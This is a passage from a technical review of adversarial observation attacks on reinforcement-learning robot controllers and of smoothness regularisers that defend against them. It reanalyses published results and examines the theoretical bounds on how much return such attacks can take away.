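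The actor receives the false observation $\tilde s$, but the critic evaluates the resulting action in the true state $s$. An earlier attack by Pattanaik and colleagues followed the gradient of $Q(\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s))$, and Zhang and colleagues found that using the true state in the critic was more successful. The earlier gradient partly moves the observation towards bad situations, such as a robot about to topple, even if the resulting action would not harm an upright robot.

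The Critic Attack would not be the strongest possible attack even if it minimised a perfect Q-function. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return after one bad action if the policy then sees accurate observations, but the attacker keeps falsifying them. An action that is only mildly harmful according to $Q^\pi$ may put the robot in a state where the next false observation does far more damage. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning can plan for this, whereas the Critic Attack treats each time step separately.

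The Robust Critic Attack has the same objective as the Critic Attack but replaces $Q_\phi$ with a Q-function $Q_R$ that the attacker has trained.

| Attack | False observation | What the attacker needs besides control of the observations |
|---|---|---|
| Random | $s$ plus Gaussian noise | nothing |
| Actor | maximises $\lVert\pi_\theta(\tilde s)-\pi_\theta(s)\rVert_2^2$ | the actor |
| Critic | minimises $Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(\tilde s))$ | the actor and the critic |
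| Robust Critic | minimises $Q_R(s,\pi_\theta(\tilde s))$ | the actor and 10,000 recorded transitions |

BCQ uses its critic to choose among candidate actions, so a deployed BCQ controller must include the critic, whereas a TD3+BC or CQL controller need not. Someone who steals a BCQ controller therefore has everything the Critic Attack requires. A false observation can also harm a BCQ controller by changing the candidate actions or how the critic ranks them.

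### A worked example

Suppose the observation is a single number, the true state is $s=0$ and $\epsilon=0.1$. The actor outputs $3x$ when it observes a negative $x$ and $x$ when it observes a positive one, so its normal action is 0. The true Q-function in this state is $Q(0,a)=-a^2$ for negative actions and $-20a^2$ for positive ones. The best action is 0, and a positive error costs twenty times as much as a negative error of the same size. Larger perturbations always do more damage here, so only the two ends of the allowed range matter:

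| False observation | Action | Squared distance from the normal action | $Q(0,a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.01 | −0.20 |

The Actor Attack picks −0.1, which moves the action furthest, and the policy loses 0.09. The Critic Attack picks +0.1, which moves the action only a third as far, but the policy loses 0.2.

This advantage depends on the critic having learned how much worse positive errors are than negative ones. A critic that estimated $-a^2$ for both positive and negative actions would rate the action −0.3 below the action 0.1. The Critic Attack would then pick −0.1 and do no more damage than the Actor Attack.

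The Actor Attack's squared distance has zero gradient at the clean observation, so its search needs a random start or added noise. The Critic Attack has the same problem in this example, because the normal action already has the highest value and the Q-function is flat around it. A TD3+BC actor is less likely to choose exactly the action its critic values most, since the imitation term pulls it towards the logged action, so the Critic Attack can usually start at the clean observation.

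A random start solves this problem, but the search can then end at the wrong edge. It ends at +0.1 if it starts at a positive $x$ and at −0.1 if it starts at a negative $x$, so each attack with a single random start has an even chance of ending at the wrong edge. With twenty starts, the chance that all of them lie on the wrong side is about one in a million.

Random noise does more damage in the example when it has no firm limit. The policy loses 0.048 on average under noise drawn uniformly from the allowed range. It loses 0.145 under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1, more than under the Actor Attack, because the damage grows with the square of the perturbation and some draws are far larger than 0.1. The Random Attack of Nguyen and colleagues uses Gaussian noise of this kind. The noise on at least one of Walker2d's 17 coordinates exceeds $\epsilon$ at more than 99% of time steps,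 so their comparison favours the Random Attack. The random attack of Yang and colleagues is a fairer baseline because it samples uniformly within the budget.

### The attacker's own Q-function

The critic from offline training may mislead an attacker, because its value estimates suffer from extrapolation error and, in methods like CQL, are deliberately pessimistic. Zhang and colleagues faced a related problem when attacking policies trained online with PPO, which learns the value of each state but no Q-function. Their attack, Robust Sarsa, learns a Q-function from the victim's own behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to offline policies as the Robust Critic Attack.

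The attacker first lets the victim run in the test environment and records 10,000 transitions in a buffer $\mathcal R$. This requires seeing, or being able to compute, the rewards as well as the states and actions. The attacker then fits $Q_R$ by minimising

$$L_R=\mathbb E_{\mathcal R}\Big[\big(r+\gamma Q_R(s',a')-Q_R(s,a)\big)^2\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal R}\Big[\max_{\hat a\in B(a,\epsilon)}\big(Q_R(s,\hat a)-Q_R(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

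The first term is an ordinary policy evaluation loss. Here $a'$ is the victim's own next action, so the estimate is of the victim's return and not that of some better policy. (Sarsa is an acronym for the sequence it learns from: state, action, reward, state, action.)

The second term makes $Q_R$ smooth over actions. If $Q_R$ were linear in the action with slope $g$, the term would equal $\lambda(\epsilon\sum_j|g_j|)^2$, so it penalises steep slopes. Smoothing helps the attacker because a network fitted to a small sample can have narrow dips that don't reflect any real loss of return, and a search for the lowest value would lead to them. Too large a $\lambda$ would also flatten the genuine differences, but moderate flattening does little harm because the search steps use only the sign of the gradient, not its size.

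Ten thousand transitions amount to ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, or a hundredth of a typical D4RL dataset. They come from the victim's policy in the right environment, and the target in the first term uses only actions that the victim would take. Extrapolation becomes a problem when the attack begins, because the search then evaluates $Q_R$ at actions $\pi_\theta(\tilde s)$ that the victim did not take in state $s$. TD3+BC's actor is deterministic, so the logged transitions contain little direct evidence about other actions in the same state. Like the victim's critic, the attacker's critic is trained offline, but on a much smaller log.

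Robust Sarsa worked very well in its original setting. On Walker2d with $\epsilon=0.05$, Zhang and colleagues found that it cut an undefended PPO policy's return from 4620 to 914, while the Actor Attack left it at 4469 and the attack based on PPO's own critic left it at 4589. PPO's critic is a state-value function $V$, so the critic-based attack had to look for the observation with the lowest $V(\tilde s)$, which wrongly evaluates the false state instead of the true one. The result therefore shows the weakness of attacking with the wrong kind of critic, and is less informative about how Robust Sarsa compares with a proper Q-function from training. PPO also trains a policy that can sample actions around a mean, so its recorded behaviour can be more varied than TD3+BC's.

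### How the attacks search

Nguyen and colleagues run every attack except the random one with five PGD steps of size 0.01 within $\epsilon=0.05$, but they do not state where the search begins. Their Actor Attack has large effects on HalfCheetah, so its search cannot have started exactly at the clean observation.

With a random start, five such steps do not always reach the edge of the allowed range. A coordinate that starts at −0.03 and should go to +0.05 reaches only +0.02. If the starting points are uniform over the allowed range and the gradient always has the same sign, a coordinate ends on average at three quarters of the budget. More steps would remove this shortfall with little extra computation, so attacks with the same objectives and $\epsilon$ could probably do more damage than the published results show.

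Yang and colleagues used two searches for both the Actor Attack and the Critic Attack. The first draws 50 random states from the allowed set and keeps the most damaging one. It needs no gradients but explores a high-dimensional space poorly. In the earlier example of a sum of 17 inputs with weights of +1 or −1, the worst perturbation moves the output by $17\epsilon$, but the best of 50 uniform samples typically moves it by only about $5.4\epsilon$. The second search starts from 20 random states, takes ten gradient steps of size $\epsilon/10$ from each, and keeps the most damaging result. It requires 200 gradient calculations per time step, forty times as many as a search that takes five steps from one state.

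The results differ greatly. The table gives scores for EDAC with ten critics, trained on the medium datasets without the defences of Yang and colleagues. Each score is an average over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.3.

| Robot | Actor Attack, 50 samples | Actor Attack, gradient | Critic Attack, 50 samples | Critic Attack, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
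| Walker2d | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| Hopper | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 |

On Walker2d, switching from the sampling search to the gradient search lowers the score under the Actor Attack by 31 points. Switching from the Actor Attack to the Critic Attack lowers it by 6 points with the sampling search and 1 point with the gradient search. On Hopper, the choice of attack matters more than the choice of search. A ranking of attacks can therefore depend on the search used with each one. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the Actor Attack with the gradient search does more damage than the Critic Attack with the sampling search.

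Nguyen and colleagues used the same search for their three calculated attacks, so the comparison between them is fair for that amount of computation. The attacks might rank differently with a stronger search.

### Results for three algorithms on Walker2d

The first results pool the three Walker2d datasets, with fifteen runs per algorithm. Scores are interquartile means, and percentages are changes from the clean score.

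| Algorithm | Clean | Random | Actor | Critic | Robust Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 73.5 | 73.0 (−1%) | 70.1 (−5%) | 43.7 (−41%) | 48.2 (−34%) |
| CQL | 55.8 | 54.9 (−2%) | 42.9 (−23%) | 36.7 (−34%) | 13.8 (−75%) |
| BCQ | 49.8 | 48.7 (−2%) | 41.8 (−16%) | 17.2 (−66%) | 16.1 (−68%) |

Random noise hardly affects TD3+BC, CQL or BCQ, even though it regularly exceeds the budget. The attacks that use a Q-function cut each algorithm's score by at least a third. These policies can therefore look robust in a test with ordinary sensor noise and still fail against a calculated perturbation.

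Which algorithm looks weakest depends on whose critic the attacker uses. CQL loses a smaller share of its score than TD3+BC under the Critic Attack, but more than twice as large a share under the Robust Critic Attack. CQL's critic is pessimistic about OOD actions, so the action it rates lowest may be merely unfamiliar. The attacker's Q-function has no such pessimism. If this explanation is right, CQL's loss under the Critic Attack is moderate because its critic guides the attack poorly, not because its policy is robust.

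An attack through the victim's own critic tests the actor and the critic together, so a policy can withstand it because its critic is bad. Yang and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared EDAC with RORL, their own more robust method, and swapped the critics that the attacker used. When each policy was attacked through its own critic, RORL led by 37.3 points on Walker2d under the largest Critic Attack. When both were attacked through the same critic, the lead grew to 51.2 points. EDAC's critic had apparently weakened the attack and made EDAC look more robust than it was.

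Against TD3+BC, by contrast, the attack does more damage when it uses the original critic than when it uses the attacker's. The original critic was trained on far more data, and TD3 adds small random noise to the next action when it computes the critic's target, which smooths the critic over actions much as the attacker's second loss term does. Against BCQ, the attack does almost equal damage with either critic.

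The comparison between algorithms may be flawed because $\epsilon$ may not be on the same scale for each. Nguyen and colleagues trained each algorithm according to its original paper, apart from some changes to the networks and training settings. The original TD3+BC normalises states, but the original CQL and BCQ do not. If the attacks on CQL and BCQ applied to raw observations, 0.05 would be a larger share of some features' normal variation, and a smaller share of others', than it is for TD3+BC. Nguyen and colleagues do not say which scale they used. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by normalising the observations for all the methods in their main comparison. The problem does not affect differences between attacks on a single algorithm, so these are more reliable than differences between algorithms.

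### Testing the claimed ranking

Nguyen and colleagues also pooled the TD3+BC results from all three robots and all three datasets, 45 runs in total. The IQM was 0.87 (87 on the usual scale) without an attack, 0.71 under the Random Attack, 0.53 under the Actor Attack, 0.37 under the Critic Attack and 0.32 under the Robust Critic Attack. They conclude that the Robust Critic Attack is the strongest and attribute its success to an accurate Q-function.

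Their appendix lists the mean score for each robot and dataset, and these means give a different order. In the table below, the first row is the published IQM multiplied by 100, and the other rows are plain averages of the appendix means.

| | Clean | Random | Actor | Critic | Robust Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled IQM | 87 | 71 | 53 | 37 | 32 |
| Average of all nine means | 77.8 | 69.5 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 43.8 |
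| Hopper | 85.4 | 84.7 | 73.6 | 39.4 | 57.4 |
| Walker2d | 68.7 | 68.9 | 67.0 | 43.7 | 49.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 79.3 | 55.1 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

The Critic Attack does more damage on average than the Robust Critic Attack, with a mean score under attack of 40.2 against 43.8. It is also stronger in five of the nine combinations of robot and dataset.

The IQM's trimming explains the reversal. With 45 runs, the IQM discards roughly the 11 highest scores and the 11 lowest. Under the Robust Critic Attack, the highest scores come largely from Hopper and Walker2d policies trained on expert data, which still averaged 102.4 and 88.6. The Critic Attack reduced the same policies to 79.3 and 67.3. The IQM therefore discards most of these high-scoring runs, which are among the Robust Critic Attack's clearest failures. Trimming the nine appendix means in the same proportion gives 36.6 for the Critic Attack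 and 33.9 for the Robust Critic Attack, matching the published order. In all five conditions, the result of this calculation is within two points of the published IQM.

Five seeds are too few to reliably rank the Critic Attack and the Robust Critic Attack in either order. If the standard deviations in the appendix describe variation between seeds, and the two sets of results are independent, the 3.5-point difference between the averages has a standard error of about 3.2. Nearly all of the difference comes from one combination, Hopper with medium-expert data. Without it, the averages are 42.2 for the Critic Attack and 42.5 for the Robust Critic Attack.

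In that combination, policies under the Robust Critic Attack had a mean score of 54.2 with a standard deviation of 44.5, so the mean does not describe a typical policy. Two seeds near 110 and three near 17, for example, would give similar figures. The attack probably lowered some policies' scores drastically and barely affected others. With five seeds, one policy moving between those groups would shift the mean by almost 20 points. The attacker trains a new Q-function for each victim, so some of this variation may come from the attacker's training rather than the victim. Training several attackers against the same policy would separate the two sources.

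Policies trained with different seeds can also differ widely before any attack. On Walker2d with medium-expert data, the clean scores average 79.1 with a standard deviation of 35.1. On Walker2d with medium-replay data, the Actor Attack appears to raise the score from 22.4 to 24.3, but this change is well within the variation between seeds. Because every attack ran against the same trained policies, comparing scores seed by seed would cancel much of this variation, but the paper reports only means and standard deviations.

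### Where the attacker's critic helps

Some differences between the Critic Attack and the Robust Critic Attack are too large for random seeds to explain, but an overall ranking hides them because they run in opposite directions on different robots. On HalfCheetah, the Robust Critic Attack is stronger on every dataset, and with medium-expert data it lowers the score to 23.8, compared with 40.2 for the Critic Attack. On Walker2d with expert data, the Critic Attack is stronger by 21 points.

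On HalfCheetah with expert and medium-expert data, the Critic Attack does less damage than the Actor Attack, which uses no critic. The quality of the offline critic seems to be the problem, since the actions it rates lowest are evidently not the most harmful. The attacker's Q-function finds more harmful actions, so 10,000 transitions can be enough to train it.

On Hopper and Walker2d, the attacker's critic does relatively worse as the victim gets better. For Walker2d, the Robust Critic Attack is 4 points stronger than the Critic Attack with medium-replay data, 2 points weaker with medium-expert data and 21 points weaker with expert data. For Hopper, it is 2, 29 and 23 points weaker with the same three datasets. A plausible reason is that ten episodes of a nearly perfect gait contain few or no falls, so $Q_R$ has little chance to learn which actions cause them. HalfCheetah episodes do not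 end in a fall, and a bad action there usually reduces speed at once, which even a short log can capture.

One could test this explanation by changing how the attacker collects data. Adding noise to the victim's observations during collection would produce more varied actions and more falls from the same 10,000 transitions. One could also compare the predictions of $Q_R$ and the offline critic with the actual returns after altered actions. Nguyen and colleagues call their attacker's Q-function accurate but report no such measurement. They infer its accuracy from the damage the attack does, and on Hopper and Walker2d the attack mostly does less damage than it does with the original critic.

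The Random Attack's effect also depends on the robot. HalfCheetah accounts for 98% of the loss in the average score under random noise, while Hopper and Walker2d lose almost nothing, so the pooled 18% drop in the IQM describes none of the three robots well. Because the noise regularly exceeds the budget, it is unclear how much of HalfCheetah's loss would remain if every coordinate stayed within 0.05.

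An attacker with access to both critics need not choose between them in advance. Zhang and colleagues run several attacks on each policy and report the lowest resulting return as their main measure. Similarly, taking the lowest mean score under any of the four attacks for each of the nine combinations of robot and dataset gives an average of 35.2, which is 55% below the clean average and about 5 points below the average under the Critic Attack alone. Taking the lowest of several noisy means slightly exaggerates the damage, but it avoids calling a policy robust just because one attack searched badly or relied on a poor critic.

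## Smoothness regularisers from online reinforcement learning and what they guarantee

Adversarial regularisers penalise changes in a network's output under attack. Researchers first developed them for online agents between 2020 and 2022. Offline work, including the KAIST defences and RORL, then borrowed the penalties and the argument that a policy whose actions barely change under perturbation cannot lose much return. A theorem supports this argument, but it is far too loose to guarantee anything about a typical trained policy, and offline training weakens it further.

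### Four training losses

Each method gives its robustness term a weight $\lambda$ in the training loss. The methods differ in what that term measures.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) introduced SR²L, which smooths either the policy or the Q-function. For a deterministic actor and a critic, the two penalties are

$$R_\pi=\mathbb E_s\Big[\max_{\tilde s\in B(s,\epsilon)}\|\pi_\theta(\tilde s)-\pi_\theta(s)\|_2^2\Big],\qquad R_Q=\mathbb E_{s,a}\Big[\max_{\tilde s\in B(s,\epsilon)}\big(Q_\phi(\tilde s,a)-Q_\phi(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

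$R_\pi$ is the Actor Attack's objective, which the attacker maximises over $\tilde s$ and the defender minimises over $\theta$. $R_Q$ penalises the same kind of change as the loss that Yang and colleagues added to CQL. The online tests used DDPG and TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. On Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, TRPO's return fell much more slowly with the penalty than without it, under both random and adversarial disturbances. Both versions of the penalty had a similar effect on DDPG.

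Zhang and colleagues derived nearly the same penalty from their bound on lost value. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call it SA-Reg, for state-adversarial regulariser. Its general form is the largest divergence between the clean and perturbed action distributions, averaged over states. For PPO's Gaussian policy it is half the Actor Attack's objective, $\tfrac12\max_{\tilde s}d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$, summed over states, where $d$ is the change in the mean action and $\Sigma$ is the policy's covariance. For DDPG it is the unsquared distance $\|\pi_\theta(\tilde s)-\pi_\theta(s)\|_2$ times a constant. For a Q-learning agent with finitely many actions, it penalises any perturbed observation at which another action's value approaches or exceeds that of the action normally chosen.

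A gradient search can estimate the inner maximum, but it may miss the worst perturbation and so understate the penalty. Zhang and colleagues also used convex relaxation, which computes an upper limit on the output change over the whole allowed set. Minimising this limit covers every perturbation in the set, but if the limit is loose, the network is penalised for changes that no perturbation can cause. Neither approach was consistently better. Under the strongest of five attacks on DDPG, the relaxation gave a higher return on Walker2d (1986 against 1210), while the gradient search gave a higher return on Hopper (1609 against 1202). Plain DDPG scored 790 on Walker2d and 606 on Hopper.

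SA-Reg uses false observations only in its penalty term, which matters because it keeps the logged or sampled experience accurate. Zhang and colleagues also tried the more obvious defence of attacking PPO at half of its training steps and letting it learn from the results, but the clean return on Hopper fell from 3168 to 174.

SR²L and SA-Reg treat every change of action as equally bad. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues proposed in 2021, takes account of whether the change helps or hurts. Its PPO version uses the advantage $A(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in that state. Andam and colleagues give the loss as

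$$L_{\text{RADIAL}}=-\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-c,1+c)\,A\big)\Big],\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data. This is PPO's usual loss with the current policy replaced by a worst case $\pi^{\text{wc}}$. For an action with a positive advantage, $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the lowest probability that any allowed perturbation could give it, and for one with a negative advantage it is the highest. Suppose an action has probability 0.5 under the old policy, and perturbations can move its current probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If its advantage is +2, the objective counts $0.8\times2=1.6$ in place of 2. If its advantage is −2, the objective counts −2.4. The policy can improve both figures by narrowing the range.

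WocaR-RL, from Liang and colleagues in 2022, looks further ahead. It learns a worst-case Q-function, which estimates the return when an attacker interferes at every later step:

$$Q_{\text{wc}}(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{adv}}(s')}Q_{\text{wc}}(s',a')\Big].$$

$A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that the policy would take under some allowed perturbation of $s'$. The robustness term is again PPO's loss, with the ordinary probability ratio but with $Q_{\text{wc}}$ replacing the advantage, so the policy learns to choose actions that remain good when later observations are false. Training needs no attacked episodes, because the minimum over $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ replaces the attacker.

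SR²L and SA-Reg are the easiest to adapt to offline training, since they need only a batch of states and the networks. WocaR-RL's target could also be computed from logged transitions, but its minimum over actions would often select actions missing from the log. Extrapolation errors on those actions would tend to make the target too low, whereas in ordinary offline training they tend to make it too high.

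### What the penalty does in a linear model

A one-dimensional fit shows what the penalty costs. Suppose the correct output is $2x$, the inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is $kx$. A perturbation of at most $\epsilon$ moves the output by at most $k\epsilon$, so the penalised loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[(kx-2x)^2\big]+\lambda(k\epsilon)^2=(k-2)^2+\lambda\epsilon^2k^2,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\quad k=\frac{2}{1+\lambda\epsilon^2}.$$

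This is ridge regression with weight $\lambda\epsilon^2$. With $\lambda=10$ and $\epsilon=0.05$, that weight is only 0.025, so the slope is 1.951, a reduction of 2.4%. Halving the slope would take $\lambda=400$.

The reduction in slope depends heavily on the form of the penalty and the number of inputs. If the distance is not squared, as in the DDPG version of SA-Reg, the minimum is at $k=2-\lambda\epsilon/2$, and the same $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$ reduce the slope by 12.5%. With 17 independent inputs, each with a correct slope of 2, an attacker can move all of them at once, so the squared penalty becomes $\lambda\epsilon^2(\sum_j|k_j|)^2$. Each slope then falls to $2/(1+17\lambda\epsilon^2)$, or 1.40, a reduction of 30%. The same reported value of $\lambda=10$ in two papers may therefore correspond to very different amounts of regularisation.

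In this example, all of the slope is useful, so any reduction adds error on clean inputs. A neural network can also have steep stretches between data points that the data doesn't call for, and the penalty can remove those without adding error. Whether a regularised policy loses clean return depends on how much of its sensitivity is useful. For example, a balancing robot has to respond differently to slight forward and backward leans.

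### The bound on lost return

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted return with accurate observations, and $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ the return under the worst possible attacker. The total-variation distance $D_{TV}$ between two action distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Andam and colleagues prove that

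$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\Big[D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot|s),\pi^{\text{wc}}(\cdot|s)\big)\Big],$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $d^\pi$ is the discounted distribution of states that the policy visits when nobody attacks it.

Zhang and colleagues published the constant as $2[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]R_{\max}$ and used the maximum distance over all states instead of the mean. Andam and colleagues found that one term was missing a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the correction is only 1%, from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, but the original inequality is false. Consider a task that gives a reward of $+R$ per step until the policy takes a wrong action, then $-R$ at that step and every later one. The policy never errs without an attack, and errs with probability 0.00005 at each step under attack. The attack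 therefore reduces the expected discounted return by $0.995R$, which exceeds the original bound of $0.990R$ but is within the corrected bound of $1.000R$.

The same example shows that the constant cannot be much smaller unless one assumes something about the task. The bound has to cover tasks in which a single mistake is permanent, and it pays for that everywhere else. With rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$ and $\gamma=0.99$, no policy can earn more than $100R_{\max}$, so no attack can take away more than that. The bound reaches $20{,}000R_{\max}\times0.005=100R_{\max}$ at a mean distance of 0.005. Beyond this point it permits the attacker to destroy the entire return, which was true anyway. (Shifting all rewards by a constant does not affect the loss, and choosing the best shift moves the threshold to 0.01.)

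A distance of 0.005 is tiny. For two Gaussian policies with standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a small distance $d$ apart, $D_{TV}$ is about $0.4\,d/\sigma$, so the mean action may move by only 1/80 of a standard deviation before the bound becomes empty. (Zhang and colleagues print about $0.8\,d/\sigma$, which fits a definition of the distance without the half.)

The bound is vacuous for a deterministic actor such as TD3+BC's, which puts all its probability on a single action. If a perturbation changes that action even slightly, the two distributions no longer overlap and the distance between them is 1. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem in DDPG by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the actions, which makes the distance proportional to $d/\sigma$ for a small action change $d$. The guarantee then applies to the noisy policy, and only within the same narrow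 limit. With $\sigma=0.1$ and actions between −1 and 1, the largest useful $d$ is about 0.001.

A different argument explains better why penalising the distance might protect TD3+BC. In their proofs, Andam and colleagues use an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For a deterministic actor it reads

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^{\text{wc}}}\Big[Q^\pi\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-Q^\pi\big(s,\pi(\tilde s)\big)\Big],$$

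with the mean taken over states visited under attack. The bracket is the drop in value that the Critic Attack tries to maximise. If $Q^\pi$ never changes by more than $L$ per unit of action, the lost return is at most $L/(1-\gamma)$ times the mean distance between the clean and perturbed actions. A small change of action then implies a small loss. The weak point is $L$, which nobody knows for these robots and which may be very large near a fall.

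Both results average over states that the policy visits, with or without an attack. An offline learner can average only over states in the dataset. If the policy visits no state more than $C$ times as often as the dataset contains it, the mean penalty over visited states is at most $C$ times the mean penalty over the dataset. If the policy visits states outside the dataset, no finite $C$ exists, and the penalty may be zero at every logged state while the policy remains erratic at those other states. An attack makes this worse by driving the robot away from its usual path.

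The mismatch is mild for online algorithms, since their latest batch comes from the previous policy $\pi_k$. Andam and colleagues handle it by adding $2\alpha^R$ times the mean distance between $\pi$ and $\pi_k$, where $\alpha^R$ is the constant in their bound. The proof works for any $\pi_k$, so one could substitute the policy that produced an offline log. The extra term would then measure the learner's departure from the logged behaviour, which the imitation term in TD3+BC also discourages. At $\gamma=0.99$, the two distances together would still have to stay below about 0.005, and a policy that close to the log would have learned almost nothing beyond imitation.

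The theory therefore supplies a motive for the penalty, and the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

### A common form for the bounds, and a penalty weight that adjusts itself

Researchers had noticed that RADIAL and WocaR-RL become more robust when combined with SA-Reg. Andam and colleagues set out to explain this by deriving a bound for each that contains both terms. For RADIAL they obtain

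$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}\big],$$

and for WocaR-RL

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^\pi_{\text{wc}}(s,a)\big]+2\alpha^R\,\mathbb E_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{TV}\big].$$

The first term of the RADIAL bound is the immediate damage from worse actions in the states the policy normally visits, and the distance term covers the damage from ending up in other states. SA-Reg limits a quantity that RADIAL's own loss leaves out.

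The WocaR-RL bound is true, but it cannot show why the combination helps because it contains no information about the WocaR-RL loss. By Kakade and Langford's identity, its first term equals $-[J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})]$, the negative of the lost return. Moving this term to the left-hand side and dividing by two gives exactly the SA-Reg bound.

Their other contribution concerns $\lambda$, which researchers normally choose by trying several values and then keep fixed. Andam and colleagues restate robust training as a constrained problem, in which the policy maximises its clean return while the loss under attack stays below a tolerance $\Delta_{\max}=\eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$. With $\eta=0.2$, the policy may lose at most a fifth of its return. In the usual method for such problems, $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier that changes during training:

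$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big\{0,\ \lambda+\nu\,(C(\pi)-\Delta_{\max})\big\}.$$

$C(\pi)$ is one of the upper bounds, and $\nu$ is a step size. The penalty grows while the bound exceeds the tolerance and shrinks once the bound falls below it. RaC-SA uses the SA-Reg bound for $C$, and RaC-Radial uses the RADIAL bound. A third variant, RaC-Mono, instead requires that the worst-case return never decrease between updates.

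The implementation departs from the theory in several ways. It estimates the largest reward and advantage from the current batch, drops the terms for the distance between successive policies, and rescales the constraint's gradient to the same length as the return's, so that $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. It also caps $\lambda$ at a value between 0.05 and 1, which Andam and colleagues select by grid search. The cap may matter a great deal, because with non-negative rewards, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\eta=0.2$, the SA-Reg bound meets the tolerance only if the mean distance is at most 0.001. A useful policy will hardly ever satisfy that, so $\lambda$ would rise to its cap and stay there, acting as a fixed weight. A plot of $\lambda$ over training would show whether this happens, but the published curves show only returns.

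All the agents compared were PPO policies with two layers of 64 units, trained online for 2 million steps. For each method and robot, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers with different settings. Of these, 432 used Robust Sarsa and the other 1,896 were reinforcement-learning agents. The attack evaluation took about 33,000 hours of processor time. Each cell below gives the clean return and then the lowest return across the three attack families, both as interquartile means.

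| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| RADIAL | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA-Reg | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
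| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
| RaC-Mono | 5335 / 4670 | 2782 / 1157 | 4434 / 1603 |

Adding SA-Reg raised the worst-case return in all six pairings, and by more than 3,000 points in three of them. WocaR-RL went from almost nothing to over 4,300 on both HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and RADIAL gained 3,434 on Walker2d. The combinations beat SA-Reg alone on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but on Hopper SA-Reg alone reached 1129, about as much as either combination.

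A RaC method has the best worst-case return on every robot, but which RaC method is best varies by robot. RaC-SA improves greatly on SA-Reg on Walker2d, but on Hopper it loses 36% of the clean return and is no more robust. RaC-Radial does worse under attack than plain RADIAL on HalfCheetah.

The size of these gains also depends on the baselines. Under Robust Sarsa on Walker2d at the same $\epsilon$, Andam and colleagues measured 803 for SA-Reg, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 2168 and 2606 for their two versions. The larger set of attackers may explain some of this gap. The way Andam and colleagues chose agents may explain more, because they shortlisted agents by clean return, discarded those that did badly against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers, and reported the best of the rest under the full evaluation. The RaC methods also had extra settings to search over, and the best result tends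 to look better when there are more candidates.

The adaptive weight doesn't remove the need for tuning either. The RaC-SA results in the table are for tolerances of 50% on HalfCheetah, 20% on Hopper and 10% on Walker2d. Raising the tolerance on Walker2d from 10% to 50% lowers the return under the Robust Sarsa attack from 4858 to 1679. Andam and colleagues recommend 20% as the most consistent choice, which seems reasonable, but RaC-Radial on HalfCheetah falls from 4680 to 888 when the tolerance tightens from 20% to 10%. A stricter constraint should not make a policy less robust, so either the optimisation is unstable or three training seeds are too few to tell. RaC-SA adds little training time, about 19 minutes on top of SA-Reg's 2.2 hours.

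### The cost in clean return

A common objection to robust training is that it lowers performance on accurate observations, which are what a policy receives most of the time. Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for this objection in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*. They trained PPO directly on its return under the strongest attacker they could find at each stage. Its return without an attack was lower than ordinary PPO's by 32% on Hopper, 55% on Walker2d, 72% on HalfCheetah and 68% on Ant.

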